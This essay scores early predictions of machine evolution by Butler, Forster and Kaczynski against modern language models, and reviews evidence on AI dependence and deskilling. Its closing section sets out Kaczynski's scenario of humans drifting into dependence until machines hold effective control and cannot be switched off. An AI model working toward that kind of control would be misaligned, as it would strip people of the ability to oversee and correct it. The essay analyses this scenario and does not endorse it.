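# Early Predictions of Machine Evolution, Scored Against Modern AI

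## What was predicted, and how to score it

Machine evolution is the idea that machines change over generations by descent, variation and selection, as organisms do. English writers took it up within a few years of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859), and novelists, scientists and magazine writers have returned to it since. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) follows the idea from the 1860s to the 1950s, when researchers built the first self-reproducing systems in software and hardware. In the works it covers, the most common theme is the fear that machines would displace people as the dominant intelligent species. Most of the writers thought the process inevitable.

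Predictions of machine evolution combine several claims, and a writer can be right about some and wrong about others. Some claims concern dependence, meaning what people would lose if they could no longer use a machine. Others concern delegation, which is letting a machine make or carry out a decision that a person used to make. Others concern self-replication, in which a system makes a working copy of itself, in hardware or software. Such a system's closure is the share of its own parts, energy and instructions that it can supply. Other claims concern what machine minds will be like, what machines inherit from people and from earlier machines, and who or what determines which machines survive. The most ambitious claim is that machine evolution will be open-ended, meaning it will keep producing new and more complex forms without levelling off.

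### The texts

Samuel Butler (1835–1902) was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he wrote "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter that the Christchurch *Press* printed on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym "Cellarius". In it he declared that machines were a new kingdom of life alongside plants and animals, called them mankind's successors, and ended by demanding that every one of them be destroyed. Six months earlier, he had explained Darwin's theory in the same newspaper, in a dialogue that Darwin called "clear and accurate" and tried to get an English editor to publish. R. A. Streatfeild collected both pieces in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914).

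Two years later he took the other side in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, drunken night-thoughts), which he sent from England and the *Press* printed on 29 July 1865. In it he corrects "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself, for treating machines as animals. He now argued that machines are extra limbs of the human body. In his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, Butler recalled that an enlarged version of the 1863 letter had come out in a London paper, *The Reasoner*, on 1 July 1865. He therefore had both positions in print in the same month, which doesn't quite fit a change of mind.

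Butler's novel *Erewhon*, about a traveller in an imaginary country whose people have given up machinery, appeared at the end of March 1872, and the first edition sold out in about three weeks. Three of its chapters, "The Book of the Machines", consist of the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do so. A local scholar wrote the treatise, and the reader sees it through the translation of the narrator, who at one point finds the text so obscure that he gives up translating it. These chapters contain Butler's most quotable lines on dependence and on mind, as well as the limb theory of 1865.

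Around the time of the first drafts, Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, presented a Cambridge debating club with a paper on a learning machine whose descendants would evolve. The paper was not published until 1994, so hardly anyone heard of it.

The novelist E. M. Forster (1909) turned the worry about dependence into a short story, *The Machine Stops*, his only work of science fiction. The *Oxford and Cambridge Review* published it in November 1909. Everyone in the story lives alone in an underground cell, and a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation. The Machine also repairs itself, until its repair system fails. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, as Taylor and Dorin point out, so the predictions he shares with Butler are not independent.

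Theodore Kaczynski, who had taught at the University of California at Berkeley, killed three people with bombs. Smithsonian Magazine counts sixteen attacks, beginning in 1978, and 23 people injured. In 1995 he sent investigators a 35,000-word essay against industrial society and offered to stop the attacks if a newspaper printed it. According to the FBI, its director and the Attorney General approved publication in the hope that a reader would recognise the author, and his brother did come forward. The Washington Post (1995) printed the essay on 19 September, and *The New York Times* shared the cost (Poynter, 2015). Much of the essay is a plan for wrecking the industrial system, but people still cite its few paragraphs of predictions about machines and decisions. Scoring those predictions for accuracy does not endorse Kaczynski or anything he did.

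### What evolution by natural selection requires

In ordinary speech a machine "evolves" whenever a newer model is better. Biologists mean something narrower. Richard Lewontin, an American geneticist, gave the standard short statement in *The Units of Selection* (1970), and it has three conditions:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble the population at large.
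- Differences in reproduction: some variants leave more offspring than others, because of the ways in which they differ.

When all three conditions hold, the population changes. None of them requires genes or even life, so it makes sense to ask whether machines meet them.

If a variant A makes up a share p of a population, and each A leaves a copies of itself while each rival leaves b, then A's share in the next generation is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). Each generation therefore multiplies the odds of A against its rivals by a/b. A variant that starts at one per cent and leaves ten per cent more copies than its rivals becomes the majority after 49 generations. Without variation, selection has no differences to act on. Without heredity, the advantage disappears at every step, because A's extra offspring are no more likely than any others to be A.

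Butler understood the essentials of this by 1862. His dialogue used the example of cats that settlers had brought to the Canterbury sheep runs. The cats multiply while quail are plentiful, but then food runs short and hunger kills the weaker and less cunning ones. Kittens differ slightly from their parents, and some of these differences pass to the next generation. He compared the result to what a farmer gets by culling a flock.

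That comparison doesn't separate natural selection from artificial selection. In natural selection, some heritable variants leave more copies than others without anyone choosing them. Artificial selection is the same process, except that people choose which variants to keep, as breeders do. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so a population of machines could meet them and still be under human control, as sheep are.

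### How a language model is made

The modern machines worth comparing with Butler's are mostly language models, neural networks that predict text. They underlie today's chatbots and agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps, using other software). To score the old predictions against these models, it helps to know how a company makes one.

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network is a long calculation that takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The adjustable numbers in that calculation are called weights. A large model has many billions of them, and they start out random, so its first predictions are useless.

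Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Software runs the network over an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and at each position compares the network's prediction with the token that follows. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. In base two, a probability of one half gives a penalty of 1 bit, and a probability of one hundredth gives about 6.6 bits. The software uses calculus to find which direction of small change in each weight would lower the penalty, adjusts all the weights that way, and repeats the process many times. To lower the penalty further, the network has to learn spelling, then grammar, then a good deal about the world that people write about. Pretraining modifies a single network throughout, with no population of competing networks.

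A pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour with examples of good answers, human ratings of its own answers, and tasks that software can score, such as writing a program that must pass a test. They may also train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation.

The finished weights are a file that can be very expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy exactly. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model. Others keep the file private and sell access to the model running on their own computers. Only a few companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable models. When one of them has a better or cheaper successor ready, it moves customers over and eventually switches the old model off, though other people can keep running the old model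 if its weights were published.

A model's "offspring" could be either a copy of its file or a successor model. A copy has perfect heredity and no variation. A successor varies a great deal, but it resembles its parent partly because of the people who built both. It may start from its predecessor's weights, or it may share only data, code and engineers with it. A lineage is a series in which developers build each model from its predecessors or train it on them.

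### Twelve claims

The table below briefly quotes each prediction. Its last column sets the criteria for success in advance, so that nobody can change them after seeing the evidence.

| Subject | Author and year | Words | What would count as a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Butler, 1872 | "we should become extinct in six weeks" | Loss of the machines kills people faster than anyone can restore older ways of living |
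| Dependence | Forster, 1909 | "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole" | Nobody who runs a vital system can explain or rebuild all of it, and repairs fail for that reason |
| Delegation | Kaczynski, in The Washington Post, 1995 | "people will let machines make more and more of their decisions" | A growing share of decisions passes from people to machines because the machines decide better |
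| Reproduction | Butler, 1863 | "these organs may be ultimately developed" | A machine system makes working copies of itself and supplies most of what it needs to do so |
| Mind | Butler, in *Erewhon*, 1872 | "so foreign to man that his experience can give him no help" | Knowledge of human minds does not help anyone to understand or predict machine ones |
| Mind | Butler, in *Erewhon*, 1872 | "a speech as intricate as our own" | Machines take in and produce language of human complexity with no person in between |
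| Inheritance | Forster, 1909 | "Let your ideas be second-hand, and if possible tenth-hand" | Knowledge that passes through a chain of copies loses touch with observation |
| Selection | Butler, 1863 | "subservience to the use of man has played that part" | Usefulness to people explains which machines persist |
| Selection | Marshall, c. 1867, in Taylor and Dorin | "might make others like itself" | Machine intelligence grows out of copies that vary and compete, with nobody choosing |
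| Relation to people | Butler, 1865 | "an additional member of the resources of the human body" | Machines advance only as extensions of the people who use them |
| Relation to people | Kaczynski, in The Washington Post, 1995 | "more dependent than ever on large organizations" | Between 2035 and 2095, individuals rely on large organisations more than they did in 1995 |
| Outcome | Butler, 1863 | "In the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race" | Machines surpass people in ability and hold power over them |

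Some of the entries conflict. Butler's limb theory and his prediction that humans will become the inferior race can hardly both be right, at least in the strong forms he gave them. He also disagreed with himself within one paragraph of his 1863 letter. He wrote that the birth of new machines "will remain always in our hands", but a few lines later he allowed that machines might develop reproductive organs.

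### The scoring rule

The credit a claim deserves depends on whether it was specific enough to be proven wrong, whether it came true, whether it did so for the reason the author gave, and whether an informed contemporary would have doubted it.

How specific a prediction is depends mostly on its dates. Kaczynski expected that, if industrial society lasted, his conditions would hold after "40 to 100 years", which from 1995 means 2035 to 2095. It is too early for a final score, but the trend can be examined now. Butler's "in the course of ages" has no end date, so his prediction could go unfulfilled indefinitely without being refuted. A prediction like that should get less credit if it comes true, because its author took no risk of being wrong.

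Scoring also depends on the conditions attached to a prediction. *Erewhon* predicts that people would die out in six weeks if they lost all their machines and the knowledge to make more. Nobody will run that experiment, so the evidence has to come from smaller losses, such as blackouts and breakdowns. Kaczynski's remarks on delegation assume that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people. On a strict reading, nothing that happens before then tests those remarks. On a looser reading, the drift he described could begin earlier, so earlier evidence can count, but with less weight.

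The question about reasons separates foresight from luck. Kaczynski expected people to hand over decisions "simply because machine-made decisions will bring better results". If firms instead hand them over because machines are cheaper, and the decisions get slightly worse, he would be right about the outcome but wrong about the cause. The cause matters because it helps us predict what happens next. People who delegate to get better results will presumably stop when the results disappoint, but people who delegate to save money may continue.

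As for the informed contemporary, there is a simple bound on what a hit is worth. Say that a well-read engineer of the author's day would have given the claim a probability p. Even an author who was certain of the outcome, and right, beats the engineer by a factor of only 1/p. When p is 0.9 that comes to about 1.1, which is almost nothing. When p is 0.05 it is 20. Butler opened his letter of 1863 by remarking how proud his generation was of the daily improvements in machinery, so a forecast of further improvement would have earned him very little. (Nobody can measure p for a reader of 1863, of course. What other people were writing at the time gives a rough idea.)

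A minor claim from the same letter shows how the rule applies. Butler thought that everyone might one day use watches and that clocks would go extinct "like the earlier saurians". The claim is reasonably specific, but it has no date and is qualified by "may". Clocks still hang in kitchens and railway stations, and many people who once wore a watch now check the time on a phone. The claim is therefore unfulfilled, not refuted. Butler's reason for it, that machines shrink as they develop, has proved more accurate than the prediction.

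### Satire, survivors and hindsight

Most of these authors had purposes other than forecasting. The 1863 letter contains a joke about the marriage of steam engines, and its call for war on all machinery is hard to take seriously. When reviewers of *Erewhon* took the machine chapters for an attack on Darwin, Butler denied it in the preface to the second edition. He wrote that he had "the most profound admiration" for Darwin, and hinted that his real target was the "specious misuse of analogy" in a different book, which he declined to name. If so, the machine chapters are at least partly a demonstration of how far a clever person can push a bad analogy. Butler seems to have taken the limb theory more seriously. By his own account in 1901, it led him to the biological theory of his later book *Life and Habit*, which he still believed "to be quite sound".

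These sentences can still be scored, since a line in a satire can turn out true. But its truth is weak evidence that the author had a method, and a character's speech is not the author's opinion. Forster gives the line about tenth-hand ideas to a pompous lecturer whom he plainly detested, so we can score the decay the story depicts, but not the lecturer's advice.

Early predictions can seem more accurate than they were if only the successful ones are remembered. Taylor and Dorin describe well over a dozen works from before 1960 on evolving or self-reproducing machines, drawn almost entirely from sources in English. Their writers range from George Eliot and Philip K. Dick to Laurence Manning and Joseph Kelleam, magazine writers little known outside the history of science fiction. With so many works, some were bound to come close to something that later happened. The American magazine editor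 John W. Campbell wrote stories with opposite outcomes. In one from 1932, people and intelligent machines live together peacefully until aliens arrive. In another, published under a pseudonym in 1935, a machine's care ruins the race that built it. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal predicted in 1929 that people would add synthetic parts to their bodies. In the same book, he proposed hollow globes ten miles across, each with twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants, which would multiply and compete for sunlight. Someone who wants to present Bernal as a prophet of human enhancement can quote the first idea and leave out the second.

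Hindsight also distorts how we score old predictions, because we already know what happened. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended and asked them to judge the chances of each outcome as if they did not know. They rated the outcome they had been told as more likely than did participants who had not been told the ending.

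Forster's story is an example of this. Early on, a woman holds a round plate that glows until she can see and hear her son on the other side of the earth, and a modern reader thinks at once of a video call. On the same page she asks him why he could not have sent his message by pneumatic post, and the characters travel by airship. Readers forget the post and the airships because they match nothing today. The text has not changed since 1909, but Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books* notes that critics mostly ignored it for much of the twentieth century, or treated it as a youthful folly, and now finds in it an "unsettling resemblance" to the present.

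The line in *Erewhon* about intricate speech needs similar care because it is the end of a question ("may we not conceive, then, that a day will come..."). Two paragraphs later, the same fictional scholar wonders whether the glory of the machines might be that they have no language, so readers could have quoted *Erewhon* as a correct prediction even if computers had never used language.

### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

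It would help to know how often people get such predictions right in general, but the evidence on forecasts made more than ten years ahead is poor. *Long-range forecasting*, an EA Forum encyclopedia entry, gives ten years as a common threshold for long-range forecasts and notes that there is no agreed definition.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed past forecasting exercises and found mainly that one can learn very little from them. Many forecasts are too imprecise to judge, and the information needed to check the precise ones may be hard to find. Forecasters seldom give probabilities, so confident claims look the same as passing thoughts. Few studies compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing changes, so it is difficult to tell how hard a correct forecast was to make. He also warned that most arguments on the subject,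 on either side, are anecdotal. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know whether to rely on its own forecasts, and he doubted that the past exercises were similar enough to those forecasts to settle the question.

Muehlhauser (2016) had first tried an easier case in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, which assessed forecasts from a famous futurist book. That book at least has a date in its title, whereas Butler gives no such date to score his predictions against.

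Others have drawn conclusions about the accuracy of long-term forecasts, and they disagree. Fye and colleagues concluded in 2013 that long-term technology forecasts had been less accurate than random guessing. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was more positive in *The track record of futurists seems … fine* (2022). He used a grading of predictions made by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and thought the results good enough to show that looking decades ahead is not hopeless. The programmer Dan Luu responded to Karnofsky later that year in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. Luu checked several well-known futurists, found that most had done badly, and thought Karnofsky's conclusion too generous.

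A writer's score depends partly on how the scorer treats vague predictions. A writer might make 100 predictions, of which 27 come true, 33 fail and 40 are too vague to judge. The hit rate is 45 per cent if only the clear cases count, 27 per cent if the vague ones count as failures, and 67 per cent if they count as successes. The choice of writers also affects the results, because people who are famous for their foresight are not a random sample of those who made predictions.

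A single percentage score for the twelve claims above would be misleading. There are too few claims, several come from the same author, and the total would depend heavily on how the looser ones were scored. The time horizons are also far longer than those in the studies, which mostly cover decades; Butler's letter is 163 years old. The claims can still be assessed one at a time, starting with the one that gives a number, the six weeks.

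## What happens when the machines are withdrawn

In *Erewhon*, Butler's fictional scholar predicts that humans would become extinct in six weeks if they lost every machine and the knowledge to make more. He counts knives, levers and clothes as machines, and he also takes away the food that machines helped to produce, leaving people naked, as if on a desert island. He weakens the prediction by allowing that a few miserable individuals might linger, though within a year or two they would be worse than monkeys.

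Butler had already tried a smaller version in his letter of 1863. He imagined that every animal in Great Britain except man died just as some catastrophe cut the country off from the rest of the world. The loss of human life would be fearful, and he thought machines would do just as badly, or worse, if people disappeared. The letter also contains a test of dependence that needs no catastrophe, which is whether people could destroy all their machines. Butler demanded that they do so, and he answered the objection that this was impossible by saying that, if so, our servitude had already begun.

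The six-week forecast deserves little credit, because an informed Victorian would hardly have doubted that people without clothes, tools or the knowledge to make them would mostly die. The thought experiment also removes everything at once, so it cannot show which machines people depend on. A reader could accept its conclusion because people need clothes, and still think steam engines were a convenience. The people of Erewhon gave up only the machines invented in the previous 271 years, and the narrator finds them healthy and remarkably good-looking.

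Dependence can take three forms. In survival dependence, people die without the machine. In output dependence, they live but produce less or worse work. In skill dependence, they do the job worse unaided than they would have if they had never had the machine. Butler's six-week scenario is about survival, and it assumes that people have already lost their skill. Kaczynski was also concerned with survival, since he thought people would come to rely on machines so heavily that switching them off would be suicide. Forster's story is about skill, whose loss turns a breakdown into mass death. For AI, researchers have measured output and skill dependence, but nobody has measured survival dependence.

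The nearest evidence on survival comes from a long blackout. Hurricane Maria knocked out Puerto Rico's entire grid in September 2017, and some places waited most of a year for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that about 2,975 more people than expected died by the following February, or roughly one in 1,100 of a population of about 3.3 million. The figure includes deaths from the storm itself, and it would have been higher without supplies from outside. The disaster was far from an extinction, mainly because people kept most of their tools and knew how to repair the grid.

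### How Forster's Machine breaks down

Forster described how people might lose the knowledge that Butler's thought experiment deletes. The "master brains" behind the Machine left full directions when they died, and each of their successors mastered a portion of them. The better a worker knew his own duties, the less he understood his neighbour's. People served the Machine "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence" until nobody understood all of it.

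People then give up their fallback, which is the ability to visit the surface of the earth. Visitors need respirators, and the authorities abolish them because advanced thinkers consider such visits pointless. A few lecturers complain that they can no longer reach their subject matter, but they soon find that a lecture on the sea is just as good when compiled from other lectures.

The first faults are small. Gasping sighs spoil the music, the artificial fruit is mouldy, the bath water stinks and the poetry machine produces bad rhymes. Vashti, the main character, complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a remedy. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee, she learns that it accepts complaints only through the Mending Apparatus committee. Nobody fixes the faults, but after a while people stop minding them, and Vashti comes to hear the sighs as part of the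 melody.

But people cannot get used to going without sleep, so they protest when their beds fail to appear. The Committee calms them by confessing that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Light and air get worse. The inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to familiarise themselves with the central power station, which is in France. Finally the communication system stops without warning, and people die in the dark in their thousands, leaving only the exiles on the surface.

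The slow start and the sudden end both make sense if the repair system is part of what it repairs. Suppose ten faults appear each month and the apparatus can fix twelve, so every fault gets fixed. If damage to the apparatus cuts its capacity to eight, two faults a month go unrepaired. Some of those affect the apparatus, which then repairs even less, so the backlog grows faster. If people get used to each defect and stop complaining, the backlog is harder to notice in time to act.

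Part of this was already true in 1909, when no single person understood the whole of a railway or a telephone network. Forster's bolder claim was that repairs would fail as a result, and recent breakdowns mostly count against it. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, cut people off from ChatGPT and many other services. By the company's own account, a database change had doubled the size of a file, which then exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that loaded it. Engineers at first suspected an attack, much as people in the story suspect that someone is meddling with the Machine. But they found the cause, even though knowledge of the system was divided among them, and most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

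Modern admirers of the story tend to praise parts of it other than the failing repairs, which are the part someone could test. The law professor Daniel Solove, in *A Century Ago, E.M. Forster’s “The Machine Stops” Predicted How AI*, credits it with anticipating life on screens and summaries replacing direct experience, but says almost nothing about why the Machine fails. Software that AI agents write and no person reads would match Forster's Machine more closely than Cloudflare's network does.

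### Lost output

The number of people who would notice the loss of AI has grown quickly. OpenAI counted about 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, reports 700 million by July 2025, or about a tenth of the world's adults. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, which leans towards large companies, 88 per cent of respondents said their company regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. None of these figures measures dependence, since someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts as a user but could go back to a cookbook.

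To measure how much people's output depends on a machine, researchers need it to be withdrawn for reasons unrelated to how people are working. This happened in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to study more than 36,000 people on GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code. They compared four working days before the ban with four after it began, in Italy and in three countries without a ban (Austria, France and Spain). Subtracting the change in those countries from the change in Italy removes the effect of anything common to all four, such as the approach of Easter.

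Overall, Italian programmers did about as much work during the ban as before. On an average day, roughly 23 per cent of users did some productive work on GitHub. The ban's estimated effect was to raise that share by 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error running from a relative fall of about 4 per cent to a relative rise of about 9 per cent. The ban did reduce one kind of routine work, the closing of "issues", which are reported bugs or requests. The chance that a user closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4 per cent.

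Oddly, less experienced users became slightly more likely to do productive work on a given day without ChatGPT, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect peaked two days after the ban and then faded. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners wrong answers they could not recognise as wrong. They cite a study in which 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and people missed the errors 39 per cent of the time. They also allow that the chatbot might simply have been a distraction.

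This is weak evidence about dependence, partly because Italian programmers could still use other chatbots and GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code. Searches for software to get around such blocks also jumped in the days after the ban, so some people kept their access to ChatGPT. "Less experienced" meant only that a user had opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later, which includes people with six years of practice. The main measure records only whether someone did any work in a day, so a programmer who did half as much each day would look unchanged, although the two economists found similar results when they used counts instead.

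Other analyses of the same ban reached different results. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, since replaced, reported that Italians released less software for the first two business days and then recovered. *Beyond Code* (2025), by Sardar Bonabi and colleagues, points out that the four-day window was short. It estimates from the ban that access to ChatGPT raised programmers' productivity by about 6 per cent and that novices also became more productive, which contradicts the finding that they did better without it. Because two careful studies of the ban disagree about whether ChatGPT helped or hurt novices, its effect on them is probably not large, or depends heavily on what each study counted.

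Outages are in some ways a cleaner test, because they come without warning and end before people can reorganise their work. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that share trading fell while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just released news. This shows that some investors had come to rely on ChatGPT to read the news quickly, but not whether trading less that day left them worse off.

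*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence on AI and work, notes that such natural experiments take place in realistic conditions, but researchers often lack data on the individual tasks. They can see that people did less but not why. The existing cases are also old, so the Italian ban is a poor guide to what the same ban would do today. Programmers in April 2023 had had ChatGPT for about four months, and it wrote short pieces of code that they pasted in themselves. In late 2026, agents write whole programs, and a firm may have planned its deadlines and staffing around them.

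### Lost skill

Measuring skill takes longer, because researchers have to test people without the machine and know how well they would have performed if they had never used it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

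Late in 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, switching it on or off according to the date of the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

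A fall of about a fifth in three months is alarming, but the number of advanced adenomas per examination, which matter most for the patient, hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Doctors were also not randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so another change that winter could explain the result. In comments that Science Media Centre Spain published as *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Tired or hurried doctors would also miss more adenomas. He doubted that people with nearly three decades of practice could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits.

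*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, searched for studies of doctors who lose skill through using AI and found direct evidence only in the Polish study of these 19 doctors. Then, in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger Norwegian trial. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three stages: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. This trial instead measured the share of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

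| Norwegian doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was gone were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure of 0.69 lies outside that range. The comparison is rough because the two measures differ, but the trial would probably have detected a loss of skill among experienced Norwegians as large as the Poles appeared to suffer. The trial is less informative about the less experienced doctors, because three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage.

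Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. If people get careless because they expect help, the carelessness may wear off once the help is gone for good. In that case, the Polish figure would be the better guide to a sudden outage, and the Norwegian one to a permanent withdrawal. A sudden outage would still be bad for patients, but doctors could recover, unlike the people in Forster's story.

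Those doctors already had a skill before they used AI, but two randomised trials tested whether using AI stops people from learning one. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), studied nearly a thousand mathematics students at a Turkish high school. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot improved results in the practice sessions by 48 per cent and the tutoring version by 127 per cent. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as them.

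Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a similar experiment with adults for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and allowed half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group finished only slightly sooner, and the difference could easily be chance. Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant to explain things scored much better than people who had it write the code.

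Both trials tested people soon after they had practised, so neither can show whether the gap lasts, or whether someone who needs the skill later picks it up quickly. A programmer may also reasonably decide not to learn a library that an assistant can already use. Still, the randomisation makes it fairly solid evidence that people learn less from practice when they let a machine do it for them.

Butler and Forster expected bodies to decline as well as skills. *Erewhon* raises the fear that the human body might shrink to a useless remnant once machines did all its work, and in Forster's story centuries underground have turned it into "white pap". There is no comparable evidence for physical decline. A hereditary change would take many generations, and language models have existed for less than one.

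### Adding up the losses

The loss of a tool and the loss of skill are easy to confuse because both appear when the tool is withdrawn. Suppose a translator working alone produces 100 pages a month. With AI she produces 130, but after a few years her own skill has decayed by 10 per cent. When the AI is withdrawn, her output falls to 90 pages, a drop of 40 pages, or 31 per cent. Thirty of those pages (23 percentage points) were the tool's contribution, and the other ten (8 points) are due to her lost skill.

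In symbols, if she produces U alone and A with the machine, and her skill decays by a fraction d, withdrawal costs her a share (A − U)/A + dU/A of her output. The first term is there from the day she starts to depend on the tool. The second grows with time, and only the second leaves her worse off than if she had never had AI. If d were zero, in line with the Norwegian trial, she would fall back to 100 pages, a drop of 23 per cent. If it were 21 per cent, the relative fall in the Polish detection rate, she would fall to 79, a drop of 39 per cent. (Detection rates are not pages, so these figures only give a sense of the range.)

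With the original numbers, compared with never having used AI, she gained 30 pages for each month she worked with it and loses 10 for each month she works without it afterward. Even if her skill never recovers, she comes out behind only if she works without AI for more than three times as long as she worked with it. On these numbers, using AI was worthwhile for her. It looks worse for jobs in which one bad month does damage that the good months can't make up for, such as flying an aircraft or reading scans.

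The arithmetic is worse for an employer that has cut staff. Suppose an agency needed 13 translators to produce 1,300 pages a month before AI. With AI it needs only ten, so it lets three go. After withdrawal, those ten produce 900 pages, and the agency would need 15 translators at that reduced skill to get back to 1,300, two more than it started with. Dismissing the three translators was comparable to abolishing the respirators. Studies that follow individual workers miss this kind of dependence because nobody in them has lost a job that the employer would later need to fill.

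### Machines as extra limbs

Butler himself made the case for dependence in 1865. In his account, a monkey first carried a stick, and after a very long time with sticks its descendants walked upright, which freed their hands to handle more things. He argued that the mind grew because the body grew. People kept adding limbs that were not part of their flesh, and became what he called "a vertebrate machinate mammal". He described an umbrella as an organ for keeping dry and a railway train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once, and wrote that a man's memory "goes in a pocket-book". He thought that a race without such tools would hardly be human, and that without new ones people would change no faster than ants and bees do.

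In his 1865 account, he concedes everything in the six-weeks claim. People would be helpless without their machines, just as they would be without their legs, and nobody calls that servitude. Similarly, someone who loses her glasses reads badly without having been enslaved by them. Both views therefore predict that output will fall when a machine is withdrawn, so evidence of such a fall cannot decide between them.

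The two views differ on what happens to the person. If machines are limbs, using them should leave people more capable, or at least free to develop abilities they had no time for before. If Forster is right, people lose the old ability and gain no new one. A little evidence supports the limb view. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it, though there were only six of them. The results for the Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot support Forster. The tutoring version supports neither view clearly, since it raised students' practice results without lowering their exam results. The difference between the two chatbots suggests that the design of the tool may matter more than whether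 people use one.

A better test would take a few hundred trainees in some profession, give half of them AI for a year or two, and then take it away for several months. Most studies so far have tested people only on the task the machine had helped with. This trial would also need to measure what the AI group had learned in the time they saved, and how quickly they regained any skills they had lost. If they were worse at the old task, no better at anything else and still behind after months of practice, that would support Forster. If they caught up within weeks, or could do useful things the other group had never learned, Butler's monkey with the stick would be the better comparison.

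## How decisions pass to machines

*Industrial Society and Its Future* (Kaczynski, 1995) described how machines could come to make decisions without anyone having chosen that outcome. Dependence explains why people would suffer if their machines stopped, but not how the machines came to make the decisions.

In paragraph 172, he wrote that once machines did everything better than people, large, organised systems of machines would do all the work, and people would either let the machines make their own decisions or keep control of them. He discussed the first possibility in paragraph 173 and the second in paragraph 174.

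Kaczynski thought people might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they would have no practical choice but to accept their decisions. He raised the objection that nobody would be foolish enough to hand all power to machines, but did not dispute it, because he expected neither a deliberate surrender nor a seizure of power by the machines.

As society's problems become more complex and machines become more intelligent, he wrote, people hand over more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running become too complex for people to make intelligently, and the machines are in effective control. People then can't turn the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

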